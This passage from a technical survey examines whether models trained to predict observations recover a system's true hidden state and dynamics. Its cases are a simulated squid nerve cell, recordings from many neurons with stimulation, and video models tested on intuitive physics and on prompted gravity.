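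The two parts can also cancel. A reading that is always too high by exactly 0.02 still moves at the true velocity, because a constant offset does not affect a rate of change. If the errors instead reinforce each other, the velocity can be badly wrong even though the readings are just as accurate.

Such differences appeared when Zang and colleagues compared two versions of the main model, one that calculates the current as a sum of two terms and one that uses five. More than 2 ms from any change in command, probes read m with an R² above 0.999 in both versions, so comparing the gate readings alone would not have revealed the difference in velocity error. The average error was about as large as the typical true velocity with two terms, but only 24% of it with five.

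### When the input gives away the answer

Voltage clamp allows a particularly clear comparison because the experimenter sets the voltage exactly. Zang and colleagues measured how well probes could read m from the command alone, from the internal variables alone, and from both. They then tested the velocities on the same 39,616 samples, all taken while the command was constant. The figures are R² values.

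| Internal variables | m from command alone | m from internal variables alone | m from both | Velocity of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.650 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The command alone does so well because m is fast. With a time constant of 0.24 ms, m covers more than 98% of the distance to its target within one millisecond. For most of a recording, m therefore nearly equals m∞(V), and a probe needs only the curve relating this target to the voltage.

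Such a probe contains no dynamics. Its reading does not change while the command is constant, so its implied velocity is zero. It can explain 97.6% of the variance in m but essentially none of the variance in m's velocity. A researcher who reported only the 0.992 might credit the model with accuracy that comes mostly from the input.

Adding the model's internal variables to the probe removed between 67% and 77% of the squared error that remained when it used the command alone. But the velocities still agreed poorly with the true equations, and using more variables did not consistently help. With six variables, results differed widely between training runs, with an average of 0.109 and a median of 0.218.

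Giving the probe the voltage also inflated its R² in current clamp. For the three-variable model, R² for m was 0.894 when the probe received the measured voltage during the rollout, 0.410 when it received the voltage the model predicted, and 0.045 when it received only the internal variables. In a real forecast the future voltage would be unknown, so 0.894 greatly overstates how well the model tracks m.

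### Fast and slow gates in other models

Other kinds of model showed the same gap for m. S4D and the GRU, a running-memory network like the LSTM, work in discrete steps, so Zang and colleagues estimated their velocities from the change in internal variables over 0.1 ms. They did the same for the main model and for a latent ODE, whose internal variables follow a learned differential equation. These are R² values for voltage clamp under familiar kinds of command.

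| Model | Reading of m | Velocity of m | Velocity of n | Velocity of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, 3 variables | 0.992 | 0.269 | 0.899 | 0.743 |
| S4D | 0.993 | 0.406 | 0.811 | 0.849 |
| GRU | 0.991 | 0.205 | 0.564 | 0.659 |
| Latent ODE | 0.983 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.387 |

The main model and S4D recovered much of the dynamics of the slow gates, so they learned more than how to fit curves. They failed mainly on m. Under new kinds of command, S4D still recovered m with an R² of 0.974, but its score for m's velocity fell to 0.195. Its velocity score for n also fell, from 0.811 to 0.296, so even the slow dynamics transferred unreliably.

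Speed also has an effect within m, whose time constant varies with voltage. In the faster half of the samples, with time constants below about 0.16 ms, the three-variable model's velocities were almost uncorrelated with the true ones. In the slower half the correlation was about 0.75, although the velocities responded less than half as strongly as they should have. The readings of m were equally accurate throughout, with an R² of 0.991 or 0.992.

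Part of the explanation may be that training gives little reward for getting m's movement right. If m is nearly always close to its target, a model can predict most of the current without reproducing exactly how m gets there. Zang and colleagues retrained some models on data with time steps half as long. This improved the predictions and readings, but the velocities were still poor.

### Is the velocity test fair?

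The test is informative about the models only if it can be passed. To check this, Zang and colleagues replaced the model's internal variables with two disguised versions of the true gates, one a linear mixture of n, m and h and the other a nonlinear mixture. After the same fitting procedure, the velocity of m scored 0.995 for the linear mixture and 0.970 for the nonlinear one. The test can therefore be passed when the correct dynamics are present in unfamiliar coordinates.

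The slow gates scored lower under the nonlinear disguise, at 0.747 for n and 0.887 for h. A score of around 0.8 for one of these gates, such as S4D's for n, may therefore reflect the probe's limits rather than an error in the model's dynamics. Those limits don't explain scores of 0.1 to 0.4 for m.

The disguised gates had an advantage, however, because probes read m from them almost perfectly, leaving at most about 0.01% of its variance unexplained, compared with 0.6% to 0.8% for the trained models. Small reading errors cause large velocity errors when τ is short, so a model could have the right law and still score badly because m was read slightly wrong. In one set of three-variable models, the amplified reading error was about three times as large as the law mismatch.

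Another comparison in the paper starts from the gate value read from the model, whether or not that value is correct, and calculates how the true equation would change it over the next 0.1 ms. A model that has learned the right equation should change it by the same amount. For m, the R² between the model's change and the equation's was only 0.14 for the three-variable model and 0.34 for S4D. The R² between the next values themselves was at least 0.998, but only because a gate barely moves in 0.1 ms.

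A model with the right law but a slightly wrong starting value would pass this comparison and fail the original one. A probe with a constant offset would do the reverse. The models did poorly on both comparisons, so neither error alone is enough to explain the results.

The choice of probe could still matter. Zang and colleagues tried larger probes and trained some to match the velocities as well as the gate values. Giving more weight to the velocities reduced their error but made the gate readings worse, and no setting did well on both. Using separate probes for the two kinds of clamp reduced the velocity error to about 20% in current clamp, but it stayed above 70% in voltage clamp. This is a success for current clamp, but needing a different probe for each kind of clamp makes it weaker evidence that the model has found the cell's own variables.

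### A model without the command

Zang and colleagues also tested a method that searches for short equations governing a model's internal variables. They trained one version with the experimenter's command as an input and another without it. Under new commands, probes predicted the gates' values about equally well from both versions (R² of 0.735 with the command and 0.740 without it).

Here the researchers scored how well the learned equations predicted the motion of each model's own internal variables, without converting that motion into gate velocities. The version without the command scored 0.79 in current clamp but −0.005 in voltage clamp, where its equations were useless. The version with the command scored 0.63 in voltage clamp. It is unsurprising that a model fails this way when it lacks the quantity the experimenter controls, but the gate readings did not reveal the failure.

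Theoretical work makes the same distinction between state and response. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a training method that pushes a model's internal variables towards a Gaussian distribution. Under suitable assumptions, training determines the true state up to a linear change of coordinates, but the rule for how an action changes that state "must still be learned". *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) investigates when data also determine that rule.

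The data must also cover enough of the possible states. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports that the state of a simulated robot arm was identifiable when the arm moved at random in all directions, but not when it pursued a goal and visited only a narrow range of positions. In the nerve cell, choosing voltage commands that expose hidden variables addresses a similar difficulty.

### How far the result extends

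Zang and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the models and probes they tested. A different probe might find coordinates in which the same models move correctly, and a better-trained model might pass with the existing probe. Their results also don't show how often accurate readings and poor velocities occur together in other systems.

All the training data came from one idealised cell with fixed constants. Changing those constants by 10% raised the prediction error by 5% to 13%, which suggests some tolerance but is far from showing that the models learned a law that holds for any squid fibre. Voltage clamp also leaves the gate equations and channel properties unchanged. In the laboratory, Hodgkin and Huxley changed the sodium current itself by replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline. The trained models have no input for such a change, and nobody tested them on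 one.

Researchers could not run the velocity test in this form on a living neuron, because they would have no record of n, m and h to compare with the model. They would have to rely more on indirect checks, such as whether the model predicts the response to a new stimulus.

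## Recordings from many neurons: predicting the ones left out

Researchers can record from hundreds of neurons in a monkey's brain at once, but no instrument records the state of the circuit those neurons belong to. Many neuroscientists suppose that the activity of a population of neurons depends on a few hidden variables, each of which influences many cells, and they fit models that infer these variables from the recorded spikes. Since the variables' true values are unknown, they usually judge a model by how well it predicts the spikes of neurons left out of its input.

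### Co-smoothing

Neuroscientists call this test *co-smoothing*. They split the neurons into a visible group and a held-out group, and set some trials aside for testing. During training, the model receives the visible neurons' spikes and learns to predict the firing rates of both groups. On the test trials, it estimates the held-out neurons' rates from the visible neurons alone. An encoder infers the hidden variables from the whole trial, and a decoder turns their values at each moment into firing rates at that moment.

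A model that receives a neuron's spikes can reproduce them perfectly by copying, even if it can't predict any other neuron. Holding neurons out prevents this copying, so the model has to predict them from something they share with the neurons it does receive.

The score is measured in bits per spike:

score = [L(predicted rates) − L(mean rates)] / (n ln 2)

Here n is the number of held-out spikes, and L is their log-likelihood, assuming each neuron fires randomly at the given rate (a Poisson process). Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. A model that always predicts each neuron's mean rate scores 0. Suppose a neuron spends half its time firing at 15 spikes per second and the other half at 5. A model that predicts the correct rate at every moment scores only about 0.19 on average, because the timing of individual spikes is random. For real neurons, the highest possible score is unknown.

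Researchers have used co-smoothing since 2008. The Neural Latents Benchmark, a public competition on recordings from monkeys, made it a standard measure in 2021. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) calls that benchmark foundational.

### Structure that the true system lacks

Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *When predict can also explain*, tested whether a high score means that a model has found the right hidden variables. They simulated spikes from a known system, the "teacher", and trained other models, the "students", to predict them. One teacher was a neural network that stored the sign of the latest pulse on each of two inputs, so it had four memory states. The 30 students had between 3 and 64 hidden variables.

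For each student, Dabholkar and Barak fitted two linear regressions. One predicted the teacher's hidden variables from the student's, as an ordinary probe would. Its accuracy closely tracked the co-smoothing score, so the high-scoring students contained the teacher's state. The other predicted the student's hidden variables from the teacher's. Among high-scoring students, its accuracy varied widely and had little relation to the score, so many of them contained activity that a linear function of the teacher's state could not explain.

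The extra structure is easy to see with a simpler teacher. In the first version of the paper, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) used a hidden Markov model that cycled through four states with occasional errors, and trained 400 students with 4 to 15 states. All of them scored well. One ten-state student almost never left a four-state cycle like the teacher's. An eight-state student had the same cycle, but it often started on a side branch leading into the cycle and sometimes left the cycle again.

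The side branch does not worsen the score because its states duplicate states in the cycle. If two states give every neuron the same firing rates, a student makes the same predictions in either one. A student can therefore move between duplicates by a rule that has no counterpart in the teacher.

The same thing can happen with continuous variables. If a model has three hidden variables and its decoder uses only two, the third can vary freely without changing any prediction. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, argue that training can reward such activity when it helps the model produce better predictions later. To prevent this, they use a decoder that is approximately *injective*, meaning that different hidden states give different firing rates. With this decoder, they reconstructed recordings from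 a reaching monkey about as well as earlier methods did, using far fewer hidden variables. An injective decoder doesn't remove the problem entirely, because extra activity can still change the rates by too little to affect the score.

### Learning new neurons from a few trials

Dabholkar and Barak propose *few-shot co-smoothing* as a remedy. They freeze the trained encoder, discard the decoder and fit a new one using only k trials. They repeat this with different sets of k trials and average the scores.

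The first version of the paper explains why this works with a small example. Suppose the teacher stays in one state for two time steps. One student uses a single state for both steps, while another uses state A for the first step and its duplicate, state B, for the second. To learn how often a new neuron fires from k trials, the first student can pool 2k observations, but the second has only k for each state. The expected loss in log-likelihood per trial is about 1/(2k) for the first student and 1/k for the second. These losses are 0.1 and 0.2 with five trials but negligible with a thousand, which is why ordinary co-smoothing misses the difference.

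Among the high-scoring students of the memory network, those with less extra structure scored higher when the decoder was fitted to just two trials. Two models of real recordings from a monkey reaching around virtual barriers had ordinary scores of 0.341 and 0.342 bits per spike. With decoders fitted to 64 trials, the first scored 0.292 and the second 0.012.

Real recordings have no teacher, so Dabholkar and Barak compared the models with one another. If every good model contains the true state plus extras of its own, the model with the fewest extras should be the easiest to predict from the rest. Across models of four monkey recordings, those with higher few-shot scores tended to be easier to predict, while ordinary scores showed little relation to predictability. This evidence is weaker than that from the simulations because models with the same design may share unnecessary structure, which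 this comparison would not detect. Dabholkar and Barak also used a loose standard for high-scoring models, counting any that reached 80% of the best score.

The few-shot score is most useful for choosing between models with the same kind of decoder, since a complicated decoder may need more trials for reasons unrelated to the hidden variables. The score measures how well a model avoids unnecessary hidden variables, but a model can have exactly the right ones and still misrepresent what makes them change.

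### Simulated circuits with known dynamics

To study such errors, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) created the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which they renamed *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* when they published it in October 2026. Researchers often test models on systems such as Lorenz's convection equations, which receive little or no outside input and perform no task. A brain circuit constantly receives input from the senses and other brain areas. The benchmark therefore uses neural networks that Versteeg, McCart and colleagues trained to perform five tasks:

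- remembering the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels;
- carrying out 15 short cognitive tasks, such as matching categories;
- moving a simulated arm with six muscles to a target, despite occasional bumps;
- remembering a stimulus through the timing of an oscillation;
- comparing two cues, using activity that is close to chaotic.

They then simulated spikes from each network's units and trained other models on the spikes. Because they know everything about the original networks, they can check a model in several ways.

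| Measure | What it checks | Needs the true system? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate R² | Do the predicted firing rates match the true ones? | Yes |
| Co-smoothing | Does the model predict the held-out spikes? | No |
| State R² | Can the true state explain the model's hidden variables? | Yes |
| Cycle consistency | Can the model's hidden variables be recovered from its predicted rates? | No |
| Input R² | Do the inferred outside inputs match the true ones? | Yes |

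State R² measures how well the system's true states predict the model's hidden activity, the reverse of an ordinary probe, so it falls when the model contains extra activity. Cycle consistency can replace it on real recordings, where the true states are unknown. It falls when hidden activity has no effect on the predicted rates.

In 35 models of the three-channel memory, co-smoothing closely followed the accuracy of the firing rates, so it is a good measure of reconstruction. Models with too few hidden variables missed parts of the true activity. Models with more hidden variables had more hidden activity that the true state could not explain.

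The problem was clearer in the oscillation task. The original network stores which stimulus it received by shifting the timing of its oscillation, so both stimuli produce similar loops of activity. As Versteeg, McCart and colleagues gave the models more hidden variables, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 and State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The models' hidden variables separated the two stimuli into different regions, as if the network stored them as different average levels of activity. Someone who chose the model with the best reconstruction would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the memory works. State R² alone might not have alerted them to the mistake, since 0.92 is still high.

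In the arm task, even a linear model produced hidden activity that looked right, although it had failed on the much simpler three-channel memory task. Every model received the true muscle lengths, muscle speeds and target positions as inputs, so much of the correct pattern could have come directly from those inputs.

### When inferred inputs replace the dynamics

In most real recordings the outside inputs are unknown, so a model has to infer them along with the dynamics. One widely used model, LFADS, has a generator that learns the dynamics and a controller that infers the inputs. A penalty helps keep the controller from inferring more input than necessary.

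Versteeg, McCart and colleagues varied this penalty on the three-channel memory. Each of the original network's eight memory states is a stable resting point, so after a brief pulse changes the memory, the network holds the new value without further input. When the penalty was weak, the controller supplied a continuous input that resembled the memory itself, so the generator didn't have to hold it. The model's hidden activity was almost identical to the true activity, but its dynamics had none of the true resting points. This gap between state and dynamics is more extreme than the one in the simulated nerve cell.

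Many models with badly wrong inputs scored high on both co-smoothing and cycle consistency. Comparing their inputs with the true ones revealed the errors, but this comparison is impossible in most real recordings. A penalty that works for one simulated circuit also may not work for another. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues expect that researchers will need to record several brain areas at once and disturb the circuit directly.

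### Three ways to make a decision

Theories of decision-making show why disturbing the circuit could help. While an animal weighs evidence, activity in some brain areas gradually builds up. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, consider three explanations:

- The activity always decays towards a single resting point, and outside input drives the build-up.
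- The circuit adds up the evidence and holds the total, so it can rest anywhere along a line.
- The circuit has two stable states, one for each choice, and its own dynamics pull it towards one of them.

These can produce identical recordings. For example, suppose a single variable x rises steadily, so that x = t. Each rule below produces this rise if it receives the right input.

| Explanation | Rule | Input needed for x = t |
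|---|---|---|
| Decay to one point | dx/dt = −0.5x + input | 1 + 0.5t |
| Adding up evidence | dx/dt = input | 1 |
| Two stable states | dx/dt = 2x − 0.6x³ + input | 1 − 2t + 0.6t³ |

If the input is unknown, no measurement of x on this path can distinguish the rules. An experimenter could distinguish them by pushing x to a new value while the other input is absent, and then letting go. x would return to zero under the first rule, stay where it is under the second, and move to the nearer stable state, at about +1.8 or −1.8, under the third.

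### What stimulation can identify

Tolle and colleagues build stimulation into a model called an *interventional state-space model*. Its hidden variables x follow

xₜ₊₁ = mₜ ⊙ g(xₜ) + B uₜ + εₜ

Here g is the circuit's own rule, uₜ is the stimulation, B determines which hidden variables the stimulation reaches, and εₜ is random noise. The mask mₜ is 0 for the variables the stimulation reaches and 1 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is called a *hard* intervention because the mask removes g for each stimulated variable, so the variable's next value depends only on the stimulation and noise.

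Without stimulation, any model of this kind has rivals that fit the recordings equally well. Their hidden variables are mixtures of the original ones,

x̂ = Mx + c

where M is any invertible matrix and c is a constant shift. A rival's rule, noise and decoder change to compensate. Tolle and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, unlimited passive recordings leave no other ambiguity. So such recordings would determine the dynamics up to a mixing of the variables, but they would not determine which variable drives which. If x₁ drives x₂ and not the reverse, a mixed version can make the influence appear to run both ways.

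Stimulation restricts the mixing. Let D be the matrix with the mask on its diagonal, and D̂ the same for a rival. Tolle and colleagues show that the two models predict the same response to a stimulus only if MD = D̂M. For each entry of M, this means

(mⱼ − m̂ᵢ) Mᵢⱼ = 0

If a stimulus sets the true variable j but leaves the rival's variable i alone, then mⱼ = 0 and m̂ᵢ = 1, so Mᵢⱼ must be zero and the rival's variable i contains no contribution from the true variable j. If, for every pair of hidden variables, some stimulus reaches exactly one of the two, the rival's variables can differ from the true ones only in their order, scale and offset.

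The theorem doesn't require researchers to know in advance which variables a stimulus reaches, because the model can learn B. An earlier version of the theory, by Nejatbakhsh and Wang, required a linear rule and a decoder made of linear pieces. Tolle and colleagues allow curved ones, but several demanding assumptions remain:

- The decoder is smooth and injective, and the measurement noise is of a known kind that does not hide the distribution of the underlying signal.
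- The next state depends only on the present one, plus Gaussian noise of constant size that affects every hidden variable.
- The rule g is smooth, and near at least one state it loses no information about small changes.
- Every state can occur, both with and without stimulation.
- The stimulation is hard, and researchers know when they applied it and how strongly.
- No other outside input acts on the circuit, except as part of the random noise.

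The last assumption excludes the problem that caused LFADS to go wrong. If another brain area sends the circuit a structured signal that nobody records, the theorem does not apply.

### Tests on simulated systems

Tolle and colleagues first simulated the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified relative of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations with two variables:

- dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + 0.5
- 12.5 dw/dt = v + 0.7 − 0.8w

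The variable v behaves like a voltage, and w slowly counteracts it, producing a repeating cycle of spikes. The models received four measured signals from each of 200 simulated recordings. Stimulation came at random times, about once every five seconds.

On new recordings, the nonlinear model ran forward for 100 seconds with the known stimulation but no further measurements. After alignment, its hidden variables had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. A linear model's trajectory spiralled towards a point instead of repeating the cycle. On the Van der Pol system, a similar oscillator, the correlations were 0.93 for the nonlinear model and 0.55 for the linear one.

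Tolle and colleagues' good results also depended on setting small entries of B to zero during training, so that each stimulus reached few variables. Without it, the correlation for the FitzHugh–Nagumo system fell from 0.97 to 0.74. Stimulation can make a system identifiable in principle, but a model trained on limited data may still fail to recover it.

The nonlinear model recovered the correct type of motion for all three decision-making systems. The linear model did so for the first two, but in the third it merged the two stable states into one. These judgements come from the best of ten training runs for each model. The simulations also left out unknown input, which is the main reason the three explanations are hard to distinguish in an animal.

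Tolle and colleagues then varied how many times they stimulated the system with two stable states, from zero to about 600. The correlation with the true hidden variables rose from near chance to near its maximum. Part of this rise was inevitable, because all the test recordings included stimulation, and a model trained without any could not have learned its effects. Stimulation also pushes the system into states it rarely reaches by itself. Varying the strength of the pulses improved recovery more than varying their timing did.

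Across these experiments, reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the model failed to recover the hidden variables, while the accuracy of long rollouts closely tracked how well the model recovered them. For real recordings, where the true hidden variables are unknown, a rollout under new stimulation is therefore a much better test than reconstruction.

### Stimulating real brains

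Tolle and colleagues applied the models to 96-electrode recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one macaque. The data included 685 trials with electrical stimulation at one of 12 sites and 686 without. They held back 60 trials for testing, so the models were tested on new stimulations at familiar sites. The encoder used about one second of activity before the stimulation, and the model then ran forward on its own. The nonlinear model's rollouts were better than the linear model's, most clearly on trials with stimulation, and the advantage held with 5, 12, 15 or 20 hidden variables.

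The human data came from one person with epilepsy who had electrodes inside the brain, and included 423 trials, 99 recording channels and 50 stimulation sites. Tolle and colleagues left one site out of training and used its position to estimate how stimulation there would enter the model. Over ten trials at that site, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one.

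This is a prediction about an intervention, since the experimenters chose when and where to stimulate. But the new site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, so a simple baseline would be to predict the average response to stimulation there. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 0.71 reflects learned dynamics. Tolle and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, because their theorem doesn't cover sites absent from training.

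Electrical stimulation may also not be the hard intervention that the theorem requires, because a current may add to a circuit's activity without cancelling the influence of its previous state. In simulations, the method tolerated some departure from hard intervention. Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing neurons with light may come closer to what the theorem requires, and they recommend experiments with more stimulation sites and more varied pulses.

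## Video: filling in hidden regions and understanding physical events

A video shows surfaces but not masses, forces or anything behind another object, just as spike recordings don't show the state of a circuit. But people know how everyday objects behave, so researchers can design simple tests for a model that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. For example, if a ball rolls behind a screen, the model should predict that it will come out on the other side.

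### Predicting pixels or a learned summary

VideoMAEv2 extends the masked autoencoder from pictures to video and estimates the missing pixels. V-JEPA, which Meta developed, instead predicts a learned summary of the hidden region. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how it learns:

1. Training hides large blocks of the picture for the whole length of a clip.
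2. One encoder turns the visible parts into internal variables.
3. A second encoder turns the complete clip into internal variables, which serve as targets.
4. A predictor estimates the targets for the hidden blocks from the visible parts.
5. Training reduces the absolute difference between the estimates and the targets.

The second encoder is a running average of earlier versions of the first. Without this or a similar arrangement, both encoders could give every clip the same summary, making the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

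Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, proposed this type of training in 2022. The argument is that a model trained to predict pixels uses capacity on details that don't affect what happens next, such as the texture of a carpet. A model that predicts a summary instead can keep the predictable information and discard the rest.

A model can sometimes reduce its squared error more by improving the background than by tracking a moving object. As a rough example, suppose a ball 20 pixels wide crosses a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and its brightness differs from the background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting the ball in entirely the wrong place adds about 157 to the total squared error, while an error of 0.06 in every pixel of the frame adds about 180.

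The argument applies only to detail that a model can partly predict, since purely random detail adds the same error however good the model is. Training a model to predict a summary also doesn't guarantee that the discarded detail is unimportant. An encoder could drop a small ball as well as the carpet, and the prediction error might even fall. V-JEPA's error is in units of its own internal variables, so comparing it with a pixel model requires a separate test.

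### Surprise at impossible events

In the *violation-of-expectation* test, developmental psychologists show infants two similar scenes, one of which contains something impossible, and record whether they look longer at the impossible one. Garrido and colleagues adapted this test by having each model predict the next frames of a video from the preceding ones, with the prediction error serving as the model's "surprise". A model passes a pair of videos if its average surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would pass 50% of pairs.

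The largest V-JEPA model passed 98% of pairs in IntPhys and 66% in GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2 and two language models from 2024 that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly above untrained networks, which were near chance.

Garrido and colleagues also compared a smaller V-JEPA with untrained networks on each physical property. These are some of the properties on which training made a clear difference:

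| Property | Test | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects do not vanish | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Moving objects do not suddenly change direction | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Objects do not vanish | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

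V-JEPA did not clearly beat the untrained networks on collisions, solidity (objects cannot pass through each other) or colour constancy. It succeeded mostly on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. To pass these tests, a model needs some record of hidden objects, so passing is evidence of state recovery, but the model doesn't need to represent how fast the objects move or what happens when they hit something. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA failed on collisions because it processes few frames per second and its training videos contain few collisions.

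### What else differed between the models

The gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 is weaker evidence against pixel prediction than it looks, because the two models were also trained on different videos. In Garrido and colleagues' own experiments, V-JEPA scored almost at chance on IntPhys when trained only on short clips of people handling objects, but scored high when trained only on tutorial videos. Even 128 hours of tutorials were enough for it to score above 70% on every IntPhys property. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same videos and change only the prediction target.

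The language models differed even more. They had learned mainly from text and had to say which video was impossible instead of predicting frames. Garrido and colleagues counted a refusal to choose as an error, and Gemini refused 10% to 15% of the time. They also chose the number of preceding frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

The choice of masking mattered less. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered V-JEPA's IntPhys score by only about five points, and also hiding the end of each clip, so that the model had to predict the future, seemed to lower the score. These results are some evidence against the idea that a model learns more physics when the hidden regions are harder to fill in or when filling them in is more like forecasting.

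### Where the surprise occurs

A model can pass the test for the wrong reason because the test averages error over the whole picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and calculated surprise for those regions alone. They first examined a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on videos from cameras worn by young children. The whole-picture and regional scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model passed on the whole picture but failed where the impossible event took place.

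That model was close to chance under either score, so frequent disagreement between the two is unsurprising, and agreement rose to about 89% by the end of its training. But better models' results also changed. When Xu and Cai looked only at the violation, a V-JEPA trained on another set of children's videos fell from about 80% to 54% on continuity, while one trained on two million ordinary clips rose from 68% to 73%. None of the four models they compared reached 50% on whether objects keep moving in the same direction.

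In some pairs, surprise at the point of the violation was higher for the possible video. Xu and Cai suggest this may happen because the possible video contains a moving object that is missing from the impossible one, and moving objects are harder to predict than an empty background. If so, the test partly measures how hard a scene is to predict, not only whether it breaks a rule.

The scores also depend on the scenes. On the original IntPhys, the largest V-JEPA made fewer errors than people did. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests similar principles with more complex scenes and moving cameras. When it appeared, most models scored at chance, while people were nearly perfect.

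### Familiar speeds and unfamiliar ones

Video generators produce whole videos from a picture or text, so researchers can measure the motion directly. In an early and influential study, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators from scratch on up to three million simulated videos of balls that moved steadily, collided or fell. The simulations were simple enough to separate learning a law from remembering examples. The generators received the first three frames and produced the rest.

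For steady motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model's average velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured the same way on the true videos. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger network reliably reduced it. A rule that repeats the last displacement would have worked at any speed, so the models had evidently not learned that rule.

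New combinations of familiar objects were easier for the generators. Kang and colleagues built scenes, each with four of eight types of object, and tested the generators on combinations missing from training. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when training covered 6 combinations, and 10% when it covered 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

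Kang and colleagues argue that outside the training range, the models imitate the most similar training example. They give two kinds of evidence:

- A model trained on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. When the training data also included mirrored videos, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left.
- A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square straight after the opening frames. The colour won over the shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind.

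The second result is very hard to explain without some form of matching by appearance. The reversing ball is less clear evidence of matching, because the training video closest in velocity would still show a ball moving right. The models also did more than look up examples. They correctly filled a narrow gap in the range of training speeds, and they predicted collisions well for combinations of speeds surrounded by familiar ones. This is interpolation between examples, and it fails when the training examples lie on only one side of the new case.

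### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

Current video generators are far larger than those in Kang's study and were trained on ordinary video. The Physics-IQ benchmark tests them on 66 filmed experiments, such as falling dominoes and splashing liquids. A typical model receives one frame and a description, and generates the next five seconds. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected unclear descriptions and removed irrelevant motion from the reference videos. Each experiment's score averages four measures, which compare where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real videos, and how closely the pixels match. Each measure is relative to the difference between two real takes of the same experiment, so a score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take would be.

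The scores have risen quickly. In June 2026, the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested scored between about 25 and 35. By September, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported 45.5 for a model trained on detailed descriptions of physical events. In November, *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) reported 55.0, compared with 51.1 for the large version of FLUX 3.

The K2V result is the most interesting of these because its video model, Wan2.2, scores only 32.2 by itself. In K2V, a language model plans how the scene will develop, an image editor draws a few frames from the plan, and Wan2.2 fills in the frames between them. O'Mahony and colleagues argue that video models are better at connecting two given states than at working out what comes next, and the gain of 23 points supports this. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, since K2V also freezes the picture once everything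 in the plan has come to rest, which removes stray motion that would lower the score.

A low score does not always mean bad physics, either, because a video can show a possible outcome that differs from the one the camera recorded. Scores also depend on wording. Better descriptions raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. Sora 2 had scored 40.6 with the original descriptions six months earlier, so a commercial model's score may not stay valid for long.

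### Asking for the Moon's gravity

A model that has learned the mechanism should produce different motion when a physical condition changes. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten video generators a picture and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction or starting speed. They then simulated each scene with many values of that condition and found the value that best matched the generated motion. This method can identify the value only if the other conditions are fixed. For example, a sliding block slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so its slowing determines only their product.

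The generated motion hardly followed the prompts. The rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 across the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correctly simulated videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error of the ten, but in one of its videos objects fell as if gravity were 11.8 metres per second squared when the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, which is about 1.6.

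Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of conditions that lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. The best model got both outcomes right in at most 42% of the pairs that could be judged, even though the prompts described the outcomes. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the concern that when a model does get an outcome right, such as an apple falling, it may be only because the prompt described it.

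Measures of visual similarity did not reveal these failures. Repeating the first frame for the whole video scored better than all ten generators on two standard measures of visual similarity and gave a lower error in objects' positions. Among the generators, the one with the lowest pixel error produced almost no motion and had the largest error in gravity.

The generators may have failed because they never learned to connect a number in a sentence with a rate of fall, so these results don't establish that they lack any model of falling. Fine-tuning on simulated videos with stated conditions reduced the errors, including for types of interaction absent from the fine-tuning data. This suggests that missing training data explains at least part of the failure.

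### What large generators can do

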